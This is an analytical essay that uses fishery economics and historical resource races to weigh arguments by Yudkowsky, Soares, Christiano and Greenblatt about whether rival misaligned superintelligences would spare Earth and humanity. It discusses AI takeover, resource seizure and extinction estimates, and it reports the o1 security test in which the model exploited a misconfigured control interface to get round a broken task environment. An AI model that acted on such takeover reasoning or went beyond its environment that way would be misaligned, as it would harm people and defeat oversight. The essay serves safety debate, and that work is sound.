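# Historical races for open-access resources and whether low-value reserves survived

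## Open access and the point where taking stops paying

An open-access resource is one that anyone may exploit without permission or payment. Ocean fish, whales and the bison of the American plains were all once open to anyone, and governments and settlers have treated inhabited land in much the same way. Competition for such resources tends to use up the richest parts first. Competitors sometimes leave the poorest or most remote part alone, and sometimes take that too.

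The question of whether low-value reserves survive a race for resources also applies to Earth. A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, and a misaligned one would pursue goals that its makers did not intend and that give human welfare little or no weight. If several misaligned superintelligences competed for the solar system's matter and energy, Earth would be a small part of the total, since it catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. They might not bother to take it, or competition might drive them to take even the least valuable resources. Nobody has observed such a contest, but people have raced one another for whales, fish and land many times, and economists have a theory of where some of those races stop.

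### Entry, rent and ownership

The theory is about rent, which is what a resource yields above the full cost of exploiting it. In a fishery, that cost includes fuel, wages and whatever the boat and its crew could have earned elsewhere, so a fisher who earns no rent still makes an ordinary living. An owner would keep others out and keep the rent, but nobody can do that under open access, which Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, define as a complete lack of property rights. Whenever fishing pays better than the next best job, newcomers arrive, and each of them thins the stock a little for everyone else. Entry ends when a typical boat only just covers its full cost, which leaves no rent but may leave some fish.

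This argument comes from the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries to one fact, that the sea's resources yield no rent. He had seen the pattern before he had the theory. In 1951 he surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, and according to Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, he found lobster landings flat for years while the numbers of traps and fishermen climbed and incomes stayed low. (Gordon wrote of "common property". Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop later objected that institutions of common property have often managed resources well, and that economists had confused them with a free-for-all. "Open access" avoids the confusion.)

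Open access lets anyone join the race, but a separate rule determines what each participant ends up owning. Under the rule of capture, whoever catches a unit of the resource owns that unit, while the rest stays open to all. In the classic American case, Pierson v. Post (New York, 1805), one man killed a fox that another was chasing with hounds, and the court let the killer keep it. *The Pioneer Spirit* (2005) credits that decision with firmly establishing the rule in the United States. Under first possession, whoever first occupies a whole asset, such as a plot of land or a mineral deposit, owns all of it. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, describes the difference as one between possessing an entire stock and possessing only a one-time flow from it.

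This difference can determine whether a poor remnant is taken. A hunter under the rule of capture decides about one animal at a time and can stop when the next one isn't worth the effort. A claimant to a plot takes the swampy corner along with the good soil, because one act of occupation covers both. Races for whole assets are also wasteful. Johnston (2005) explains in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* that each entrant ignores how much his effort lowers everyone else's chance of winning, and that the rush can push claimants onto land before farming it is profitable. The model that follows covers only capture.

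### The fishery model

Gordon's equations did not include time. He assumed that the fish population settles at a lower level the more people catch. Parent and colleagues show from his letters that it was the biologist Milner Schaefer who, in 1957, joined the economics to a proper account of how a population grows. The combined model is named after both men, and *Bioeconomic Models*, from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), gives a standard statement of it.

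Begin with the animals. Let X be the number alive and K the number that the environment can support. Left alone, the population grows each year by

rX(1 − X/K),

where r is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded population. Growth is slow when few animals remain to breed, slow again near K, where food and space run short, and fastest at half of K.

Now add E boats. Each boat catches a fraction q of the population in a season, so the whole fleet takes qEX. The fraction q, the catchability, stands for everything that makes a boat effective, from engines and nets to knowing where to look. If each animal sells for a price p, and a boat costs c to run for a season, the fleet's profit is

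pqEX − cE = (pqX − c)E.

Boats join while the term in brackets is positive and leave while it is negative. It equals zero when

X* = c/(pq).

The zero-profit stock, X*, is the amount of a living resource left when further exploitation only just covers its cost. The population holds steady there only if the catch, qEX*, equals natural growth, rX*(1 − X*/K), so the fleet size is E = (r/q)(1 − X*/K).

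In a simple example, a population has room for 100,000 animals and grows at up to 5% a year (r = 0.05). An animal sells for 10, a boat costs 100 per season, and each boat catches 0.1% of the population in a season (q = 0.001). The first boat catches 100 animals and makes a profit of 900. This profit attracts more boats. When the fleet has cut the population in half, a boat catches 50 animals and still makes a profit of 400. At 10,000 animals, a boat catches 10 and earns 100, which only covers its costs, so nobody has a reason to join or leave. The zero-profit stock is therefore 10,000, a tenth of the original population. At that level the population grows by 450 animals a year, which equals the catch of 45 boats.

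A fleet may overshoot that point before settling there. In FAO's simulation of a fishery for 3.5 million tonnes of open-sea fish, the equilibrium is 578 vessels. The fleet grows past 630 before losses drive some vessels out, and vessels enter and leave for about 50 years before the number settles.

Boats keep joining an open-access fleet because each owner counts only their own catch, not the loss to others. In the worked example, 25 boats give the largest sustainable catch, 1,250 animals a year. If a 26th boat joins, it catches 48 animals a year once the population has adjusted. These are worth 480, enough to make joining worthwhile for its owner. But the fleet's total catch falls to 1,248, because the other 25 boats together catch 50 fewer animals. A sole owner would count that loss and send out only 22 or 23 boats, half the open-access fleet of 45. This would keep about 55,000 animals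 alive and earn a rent of roughly 10,000 a year, while the open-access fleet earns no rent.

Rent vanishes completely only when there are very many users and all are alike. Lueck and Miceli show that, with n identical users, each expands until a weighted average of the marginal and average product equals the cost of effort, with weight 1/n on the marginal product. For the long-run catches in the example, this gives a fleet of 45n/(n + 1) boats. Two rival companies would run 30 boats in total and leave 40,000 animals. Nine companies would leave 19,000. A few rivals would therefore stop well before reducing the stock to the zero-profit level, provided that each plans for its long-run catch and trusts that the animals it leaves today will be there tomorrow. Users with unusually low costs also keep some rent however many others join, and Lueck and Miceli point out that this gives them a reason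 to resist any scheme to close the resource.

### What sets the size of the remnant

In the model, some animals survive even if no one tries to spare them, because catching the last ones costs more than they sell for. But the 10,000 survivors depend on three numbers that have nothing to do with what the animals need, and each can change.

| Change from the worked example | Zero-profit stock | Boats | Yearly catch |
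|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 45 | 450 |
| Cost of a boat-season halves | 5,000 | 47.5 | about 238 |
| Price doubles | 5,000 | 47.5 | about 238 |
| Catchability rises tenfold | 1,000 | about 5 | about 50 |
| Cost halves and catchability rises tenfold | 500 | about 5 | about 25 |

In the fourth row, better equipment leaves a tiny fleet hunting a tiny population, and each boat earns the same as before. Anyone who judged the pressure on the animals by the number of boats would wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

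The formula for X* does not include r or K, so the size of the remnant does not depend on how fast the animals breed or how many there were at the start. The same margin applies to resources that do not grow. Miners, for example, leave a vein in the ground when its metal would sell for less than the cost of digging it out.

The model also covers a second kind of remnant, a poor ground that nobody has hunted. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues, 2006) states that hunting begins only if it is profitable at full abundance, which means pqK must exceed c. On a ground that can support only 8,000 animals, for example, a boat would catch at most 8 in a season. At the original cost it would lose money, so the ground would stay untouched. If the cost halved, boats would arrive and hunt the population down to 5,000. Such a ground is protected only as long as hunting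 there is unprofitable.

The slaughter of the plains bison shows how fast such a gap can close. In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into industrial leather. In *Buffalo Hunt*, Taylor (2011) estimates that 10 to 15 million bison then lived on the Great Plains. Hunters killed nearly all of them in little more than ten years, and by the late 1880s fewer than 100 remained wild there. In the model's terms, p jumped and then stayed high, because cattle hides were a close substitute traded on a large world market, so even a huge supply of bison hides barely moved the price. Taylor had to reconstruct the exports from trade statistics that did not separate bison from cattle, and other historians have put more weight on the Army and the railroads. But his account fits the speed of the killing, which the slow advance of farms does not explain well. The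 collapse of the herds is consistent with the formula, which offers little reassurance because c/(pq) can be very small.

### Assumptions that could fail

In the model, some animals survive because each one costs more to catch as animals become scarce, while its price stays the same. But catching costs may not rise with scarcity, or the price may rise too.

The more familiar worry is that collectors and gourmets sometimes pay more for a species because it is rare. In a model by Courchamp and colleagues, if the price of an animal always exceeds the cost of finding it below some population size, hunting makes the species rarer, which raises the price and encourages more hunting until none are left. The researchers also found that rarer butterflies in Papua New Guinea and rarer wild sheep and goats fetched higher prices after allowing for size, though they concede that such correlations do not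 prove the mechanism.

Costs get less attention and may matter more. The term qEX makes catches fall in proportion to the population, as they would if the animals stayed evenly spread. But fish that school and animals that herd draw together as their numbers fall, so a boat that finds a school still fills its nets. Burgess, Costello and colleagues (2017), in *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction*, replace X in the catch equation with X raised to a power β. A 1% fall in the population then cuts the catch per boat by β% and raises the cost of each animal by the same percentage. In the worked example, β was 1. If β is instead 0.5, and a boat still catches 100 animals from the full population and gives up when its catch falls to 10, the population must shrink to a hundredth of its original size before boats stop. That leaves 1,000 animals, compared with 10,000 when β was 1. At β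 = 0 the catch never falls, so if hunting is profitable at the start, it remains profitable down to the last animal.

Burgess and colleagues combine the two effects in one condition. Let f be the percentage by which the price rises when supply falls by 1%. Hunters can profitably exterminate a species if f is greater than β (or if the two are equal and hunting the last animals still pays). From 96 published estimates for fish and other aquatic products, they report a median f of 0.22, and only 0.12 for the prices paid directly to fishers. California abalone was unusual, with an f near 1. Rising prices alone will therefore seldom exterminate an aquatic species, but they can where the animals also bunch together, as the California sardine did. According to Johnston, sardine catches grew with few pauses from 1917 until 1946, and the fishery had collapsed completely by 1952.

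Another weak point is the logistic growth curve, in which any population above zero recovers once the boats leave. Real animals may need a minimum number to find mates or defend themselves. FAO therefore limits the prediction of survival to cases where the zero-profit stock exceeds the smallest viable population. If the animals in the example needed a population of 2,000 to sustain themselves, they would survive a halving of costs but not the tenfold gain in catchability, even though the hunters would stop with 1,000 still alive.

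Boats also don't leave as soon as they stop making money. Suppose a boat costs 100 per season, and 60 of that pays for a hull that is useless for anything else. Its owner will keep going as long as the catch covers the other 40, which in the example means until the stock falls to 4,000 animals. Johnston holds that open access rarely exterminates a species, and that it can do so mainly when boats are slow to leave. The breeding rate doesn't affect the zero-profit stock, but a slow-growing population has less margin for survival while the surplus boats wear out. In Taylor and Weder's (2023) model, in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, species die out in order of growth rate, slowest first.

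The model's most basic assumption is implicit: people kill an animal only for the price it brings, and nothing else harms it. But a boat hunting a more valuable species will also take a scarce one at almost no extra cost, and farmers clear forests for their soil regardless of what the birds there would sell for. Low value therefore protects a remnant population only from people who would hunt it for its own sake. Taylor and Weder find that habitat loss and hunting are worse together than apart, because a shrinking habitat takes away the extra growth that would otherwise help a thinned population recover.

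### Claimed, used or destroyed

Survival is less clear for a place than for a herd of animals, which survives if enough of them stay alive. In a race for resources, a place can be claimed, used or destroyed. It is claimed when someone asserts ownership or control over it, used when someone extracts something from it or puts it to work, and destroyed when it can no longer support what lived there. These often happen together, but none requires the others. A government can draw a border around a desert and never send anyone. Herders can use a pasture for centuries without owning or ruining it. Runoff from a mine can destroy a valley downstream that nobody wanted, which is an example of by-product harm, meaning damage to a place from activity aimed at something else. Anyone who asks whether a poor region "was taken" has to say which of the three they mean, because the people who live there may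 hardly notice a claim but can't live through destruction.

A place may survive for one of three reasons, and the reason affects how long it lasts. First, nobody may have found it worth taking. The fishery model describes this kind of place, a residual reserve, which lasts until prices, costs or technology change. Second, rivals may have bound themselves to leave it, which makes it an agreed reserve. The agreement can protect even a place that would be profitable to take, for as long as the parties keep their word or can make one another keep it. Third, someone who could have taken the place at a profit may have preferred not to. This restraint needs no treaty, but under open access everyone able to take the place must share that preference, since a single party who doesn't is enough to end the protection.

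While a place is worthless, observers can't tell which of the three explanations applies. A barren coast under a treaty may owe its condition to the treaty or to its barrenness, and a power that praises its own restraint there has given up nothing. We can distinguish the explanations only when taking becomes profitable, so the informative moments in the history of any such place are when a new market, ship or machine made it worth having.

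## The case that rivals leave nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligences that don't care about humans would leave them nothing, however much else there was to take. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) answers a claim common among effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development. They say the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth.

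### The price of sparing Earth

Earth's radius R is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 million kilometres. The share of sunlight that falls on it is therefore

πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

If a superintelligence built a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical mass of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light, it would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit. That would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the light it could otherwise collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would still refuse to give.

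Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth's sunlight would give the superintelligence slightly less energy for everything it wants. It would have no reason to accept even that small loss unless it values something on Earth that needs sunlight. The last fish in a thinned stock are protected because they are expensive to find, but Earth's sunlight has no such protection. A collector between Earth and the Sun would take about as many resources to build as any other and catch as much light, so a builder who found the rest of the swarm worthwhile would have no reason to omit it.

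One objection is that the comparison proves too much, because rich people do give money away. Yudkowsky agrees that they do. But if Arnault bought a $77 cookie, his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. Even if he gave $77 at a time to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible causes than that. Yudkowsky adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. Whether a superintelligence kept people alive would therefore depend on whether it wanted to, not on the size of the solar system.

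This reply works, but it narrows the argument. Yudkowsky needs only the claim that wealth does nothing for humans unless its owner has some wish to spend it on them, not that billionaires are stingy. Whether superintelligences would have such a wish is a separate question, and because they would need to give up so little, even a very weak wish could be enough.

### Why trade might not protect the weaker party

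Humans might instead offer to trade for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much when he could buy one for less elsewhere.

People who are more hopeful about trade often cite comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

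| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both, but it could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hot dog. So Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, then trades 15 of the hot dogs for 30 Freedonian buns. Both countries end up with what they wanted, and the trade saves Sylvania five hours and Freedonia one.

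The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing and keep their land. Suppose that Sylvania's fields would save Freedonia three hours of work if it farmed them itself, and that seizing them would cost it one hour. Freedonia would then gain two hours by conquest and only one by trade. More generally, a stronger party does better by taking land than by trading with the people on it when

L − C > T,

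where L is the value of the land to the stronger party, C is the cost of taking it, and T is the gain from trade. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas. Ricardo's principle did not imply that they would become richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more to Europeans than the labour of the people living on it. (The example doesn't settle whether Europeans would take the poorest land as readily as the best.) Similarly, when cars arrived, it was not always profitable to pay horses enough hay to live on.

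Some writers who discuss comparative advantage accept parts of this case. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* predicts that people will keep doing work that calls for judgement, but grants that the principle does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the market wage may be too low to live on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory predicts mutual gains only under conditions that a superintelligence would probably not meet. For instance, a superintelligence could take what it wanted without offering anything in return.

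For Earth, T is probably tiny. Yudkowsky remarks that it would be strange if humans could do more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standards. But the inequality is less decisive for poor land than for rich land. If L is small, even a modest C can make taking the land unprofitable, so the argument about trade shows that a place of little value is in danger only if C is also very small.

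### Why restraint by a few would not be enough

The sunlight argument assumes that some superintelligence would try to collect all of the Sun's light, rather than each taking a few gigawatts and stopping. Yudkowsky thinks that the companies building AI would not settle for AIs that stopped there. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen startups would carry on. Similarly, many people would stop working after earning a million dollars, but some, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

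He also expects training on hard problems to produce persistent AIs. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden text. The server had failed to start, but o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the text. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, since o1 stopped once it had the text.

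Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that a satisficer, an agent that only needs to meet its goal well enough, might do so most easily by building a helper that maximises without limit. Nothing in its goal would count against this. He also expects training to produce AIs with a jumble of preferences. If more energy could always satisfy even one of those preferences a little better, an AI would have reason enough to enclose the Sun. This last step depends on the conjecture that goals without limits are simpler, and therefore more likely to emerge from training, than goals with limits on space, time and effort.

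The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will show restraint. If each of ten superintelligences independently had a 90% chance of leaving Earth alone, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35%. With twenty, it would be about 12%. A restrained rival improves these odds only if it is willing and able to defend Earth against the others.

Competition also changes who holds power. Suppose that nine restrained agents each grow by 5% per period, while a tenth, equal in size at the start, takes more and grows by 10%. After 100 periods, the tenth controls about 92% of the total. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI development. Developers could try to select against selfishness, but that might make their AIs less competitive, and other people could still build selfish ones.

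Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out the most detailed version of the selection argument. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who spread from star to star when nobody can enforce ownership of a star before reaching it. Whoever arrives first gets the whole site, a rule called first possession. Colonists vary in how fast they use up a site and move on. The slower ones fall behind, so the frontier soon consists only of the fastest. As good sites fill up, colonists start trying worse ones. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) adds that latecomers have to accept what the first wave left, and that even a few colonists who stayed behind could go on to fill almost every remaining site.

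But Hanson's colonists also leave a lot behind. The first wave takes whatever supports fast growth and ignores resources that yield slowly, much as a wildfire burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Hanson used the model to explain how a colonization wave could have passed our solar system without touching it. So selection for speed can spare a slow-yielding place until slower colonists arrive. The model also requires distances too great for colonists to coordinate, whereas rivals within one solar system could threaten or bargain with one another. Hanson gave his assumptions "at least a 5 percent chance" of fitting at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

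The strength of selection against restraint also depends on the size of the sacrifice. Selection is strong when agents hold back a lot, as in the earlier example, where restraint halved an agent's growth rate. An agent that gave up only Earth's share of sunlight would lose 4.5 ten-billionths of its growth rate. At 10% growth per period, it would take about 17 billion periods to fall to half the size of an otherwise identical rival. Selection would therefore have almost no effect on such an agent, unless sparing Earth also delayed it at a critical point in the race.

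Other critics doubt that AIs would compete this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes the drive to seize resources to natural selection, which favoured organisms that kept food from their rivals. Developers select AI for usefulness, so it need not acquire that drive. This is a reasonable doubt about whether AIs will become grasping, but it is less reassuring if several misaligned ones already exist and each can do more with more energy. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) observes that plankton compete fiercely for light, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. Ruthless competition can produce great variety, but that doesn't mean the competitors leave any light unused, and a varied group may well exploit more kinds of places than a uniform one.

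### What an indifferent AI would do with the biosphere

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, addresses a different hope, that an AI with no feelings about humans would have no reason to harm them. He estimates, from memory and without having checked the figure for years, that burning the biosphere would yield as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. That is very little next to the Sun's output, but an AI can harvest both, so Soares thinks the relevant question is whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

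An AI that ignored the biosphere could still destroy it, since Earth would freeze if a Dyson swarm enclosed the Sun. Such by-product harm requires no malice. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with orangutans in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), most people wish orangutans well, but people destroy their habitat anyway because they want the land.

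Soares's remaining reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt. If he is right, Earth has denial value, meaning what a party gains by keeping a place out of a rival's hands. A planet with no useful energy or minerals would still be worth seizing if a rival could come from it.

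In the discussion below the post, Soares stressed that he was describing an AI completely indifferent to humans, and that its indifference needs a separate argument. He also said that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. His reasons therefore apply most directly to a single victor. If there were several rivals, each would also have to consider what an attack on Earth might provoke. Others are less pessimistic than Soares, including Ryan Greenblatt, who gives humanity a substantial chance of surviving a misaligned takeover.

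### Whether AIs might preserve humans

Horses became much rarer after cars replaced them, and Soares notes that many of those still alive exist because some people like having them around. AIs might keep humans for a similar reason, as people keep nature reserves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this idea in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book. They mainly expect AIs to have strange desires that don't include conserving nature, but they also argue that a desire to conserve nature would do humans little good.

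People are selective about which parts of nature they want to preserve. They campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. Many would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. If people had the technology, they might redesign the flies to cause less pain, and few would call that a betrayal of conservation. An AI with similarly mixed values might keep humans but remove their capacity for loneliness or music.

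In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an AI that spends a billionth of its resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might count nematodes, the most numerous animals, as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts. They argue that flourishing humans are seldom the most efficient means to any other end, so an AI would have to value precisely that outcome to bring it about.

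This is a better argument against a happy future than against survival. Someone who keeps an altered panda still keeps something, and in some reserves people have mostly left the animals alone. Soares would not count an optimised imitation of humanity as survival. A reader who would count it, or who expects the changes to be small, can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about mixed motives and still expect some remnant of humanity to survive.

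### What the view implies about past races

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on how powerful agents behave in general, so it should also hold, at least roughly, for people who raced for resources. It has four implications for history:

1. Remnants shrink or disappear as the cost of taking them falls.
2. Rivals take worthless places too, whether for a small gain, in case they become useful, or for their denial value. A line on a map is weak support for this, because Yudkowsky and Soares predict use and destruction as well as claims.
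3. Restraint by some competitors does not save a place as long as others are free to take it.
4. If a place stays intact after taking it has become profitable, someone with the power to protect it cared about what was there.

The fourth is the hardest to test because people can easily assume that somebody must have cared about a place simply because it survived. A fair test needs independent evidence of the protectors' motives, such as what they said or paid before the outcome was known. The clearest counterexample would be a valuable place that rivals spared purely out of self-interest, for example because each feared the losses from fighting the others for it.

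## The case that something is spared

People who expect some of a resource to survive a race for it give three reasons. Taking the last of it may cost more than it yields. The winners may care slightly about whoever lives where it remains. Or they may gain more by letting people keep their property, either because they want what those people produce or because they fear for their own property. Any one of these could be enough to save a place, but each can fail for its own reasons.

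### Hunters who leave before the animals run out

Johnston wrote his account of the rule of capture to correct what he calls a folk belief, that open access by itself destroys species and ecosystems. He expects a cycle instead, in which plentiful animals attract hunters, who thin the population until poor catches drive some of them into other work, and the population then recovers until hunting is profitable again. As in the fishery model, this cycle requires that catches fall as animals become scarce, that hunters can leave for other work, and that the population can recover once they do. It also requires that nobody pays the hunters to keep hunting.

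Johnston puts most weight on payments. He argues that governments should have made it easier to leave fishing and similar trades, but that they usually subsidised them, and he blames this for the most serious collapses. The fishery model shows how a subsidy could do so much damage. If a government pays each boat s per season, the zero-profit stock becomes

X* = (c − s)/(pq).

In the earlier example, a boat cost 100 per season and 10,000 animals survived. A subsidy of 50 would reduce the number of survivors to 5,000, and a subsidy of 90 would reduce it to 1,000. With a subsidy of 100, the owners would bear no cost and could profitably hunt the last animal.

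The value of denying a resource to a rival has the same effect as a subsidy. Suppose fishing some distant waters costs a state 100 per season. If the state gains 90 from keeping a rival out, its boats will stay there even when the catch brings in only 10. Low profit therefore protects a poor place only from people whose sole interest is what it yields.

### Land that people take before it pays

A more serious objection is that these cycles occur only when people take a resource one unit at a time. When people claim whole plots under first possession, they may rush onto land that is still losing money. Johnston uses a model that economist Clive Southey developed for homesteading to explain how early they will arrive.

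Suppose that clearing a plot costs 100 and the interest rate is 5%. A farm there would lose money today, but its yearly profit rises by 1 each year. An owner with secure title would wait until the profit reached 5, which covers the interest on the 100. If the plot goes to whoever farms it first, nobody can afford to wait that long. When the current yearly profit is π, the whole stream of future profits, including early losses, is worth

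π/0.05 + 1/0.05² = 20π + 400.

This equals the clearing cost of 100 when π is −15. A settler will therefore start farming while the plot still loses 15 a year, 20 years before a secure owner would. If clearing alone earns the title, settlers will clear the land even earlier, about 28 years before farming breaks even, and leave it idle until then.

Under first possession, people may claim poor land even when they expect a loss from it. An idle claim harms the land less than a working farm does, but it also determines who may use the land once it becomes valuable.

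Johnston adds the qualification that the rush is severe only when there are many contestants for the available resources. Where resources are abundant and claimants few, they have little reason to hurry. A handful of superintelligences dividing a whole solar system might therefore ignore its worst parts for some time, unless they wanted to deny them to rivals.

### A slight concern for whoever is there

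Earth is such a small part of the solar system that Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if AIs care almost nothing about humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has debated the point at length with Soares, doubts that AIs would be that indifferent. The kindness he has in mind is a willingness to use some resources to give weak creatures what they themselves want. Liking how cows look would not count, since someone who liked only that might replace them with prettier ones.

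Christiano thinks that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist. Humans are also the only known example of an intelligent species, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on this. A mind with many preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and satisfying such a weak preference takes so few resources that competition would hardly select against it. AIs also learn by imitating people, in a setting where considerate behaviour is usually rewarded. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

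The human example is less comforting than it seems because people spend something on protecting cattle but far more on eating them. A slight kindness helps only where no stronger desire conflicts with it. Still, the debate made Soares somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would keep the people who already exist alive but warp them.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much misaligned AIs that had seized effectively all power would lose by sparing humans. If the AIs had no reason to keep humans alive, he expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry that boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere. But sparing people would probably delay that industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth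 of the resources they could ever reach in the universe.

Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would also take less than a billionth of available resources, but more than keeping people alive in a shelter while industry ruined the planet. Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. A sufficiently stingy AI might therefore spare people but not Earth.

He estimates an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. The motive could be their own or come from someone else who cared and would offer the AIs something in return, such as an alien civilisation they met later. He allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that a motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for the possibility of a much stronger motive, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone. He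 adds about 5% for the takeover itself and about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill or transform people.

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5.

These figures are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can reject near-certain extinction and still expect about four billion deaths.

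### What sparing humans would cost in a race

Greenblatt lists three situations in which a slight motive to spare humans would not be enough. An AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. It might never get round to sparing anyone, just as people and organisations seldom act on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take little effort. Or several AIs might be in a massive industrial race, unable to coordinate, and any one that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial share of its resources.

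The third situation matters most for rival superintelligences, and the figure of a billionth is misleading there. It compares a delay with everything the AIs will eventually own, but in a race the relevant measure is how far the delay puts one AI behind the others. If industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month ends up with half as much industry as an otherwise equal rival. If industry doubles every year, the same pause leaves it with about 6% less. Either loss could be decisive if the leader can then seize what the others have.

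The danger would be greatest early on, while most mines, factories and power plants were still on Earth. Once most industry had moved into space, an AI could leave Earth alone without falling noticeably behind. An agreement could also remove the problem at any stage, because if every rival paused for the same month, none would lose ground. Much therefore depends on whether the AIs can make such an agreement and check that the others keep it.

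Greenblatt adds that with more rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, such as those from a pandemic. His 25% chance of extinction covers all kinds of takeover, so the chance should be higher in an uncoordinated race.

### Whether a slight concern earns a slight share

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something does not mean devoting a small share of one's resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than giving 1% of the pantry to apples. Likewise, a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and to devote that much to Earth, an AI would have to prefer Earth to everything else it could do with the galaxy.

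The disagreement is about what kind of preference an AI would have. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to preserve Earth. An AI that sets aside a billionth of its resources for humans will give up the galaxy. But if it values Earth's survival at a fixed amount, say a thousandth of a galaxy, it will keep the galaxy, no matter how many others it can reach.

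Greenblatt replied that he had meant the first kind. He thinks it is fairly natural, because even people with broadly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone, since it would have no reason to favour the beings who were already using that matter. The commenter thought setting aside a share made sense for humans, but not for an AI that had learned its goals by trial and error.

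The objection means that a small concern might not be enough, but it doesn't show that AIs would have only the second kind of preference. Nobody has observed a superintelligence choosing between a galaxy and a populated planet. Greenblatt's 85% depends heavily on which kind of preference developers would produce by accident.

### Rivals that want what humans produce

An AI's self-interest might protect people even if the AI cared nothing for them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, draws on economists who study why rulers who could take everything often take only part. He imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight but wants zinc, which humans produce. Several equally strong superintelligences each control their own area, so people who are robbed in one area can move some of their production to another.

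The AI can seize all the zinc at once, which is worth S to it. After that, it gets only a smaller amount, s, each year, because people have fled. Or it can skim a moderate amount, T, every year and leave enough for people to stay. If zinc received next year is worth δ times as much to it as zinc received now, skimming is the better choice when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

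For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will skim as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and doesn't have to die.

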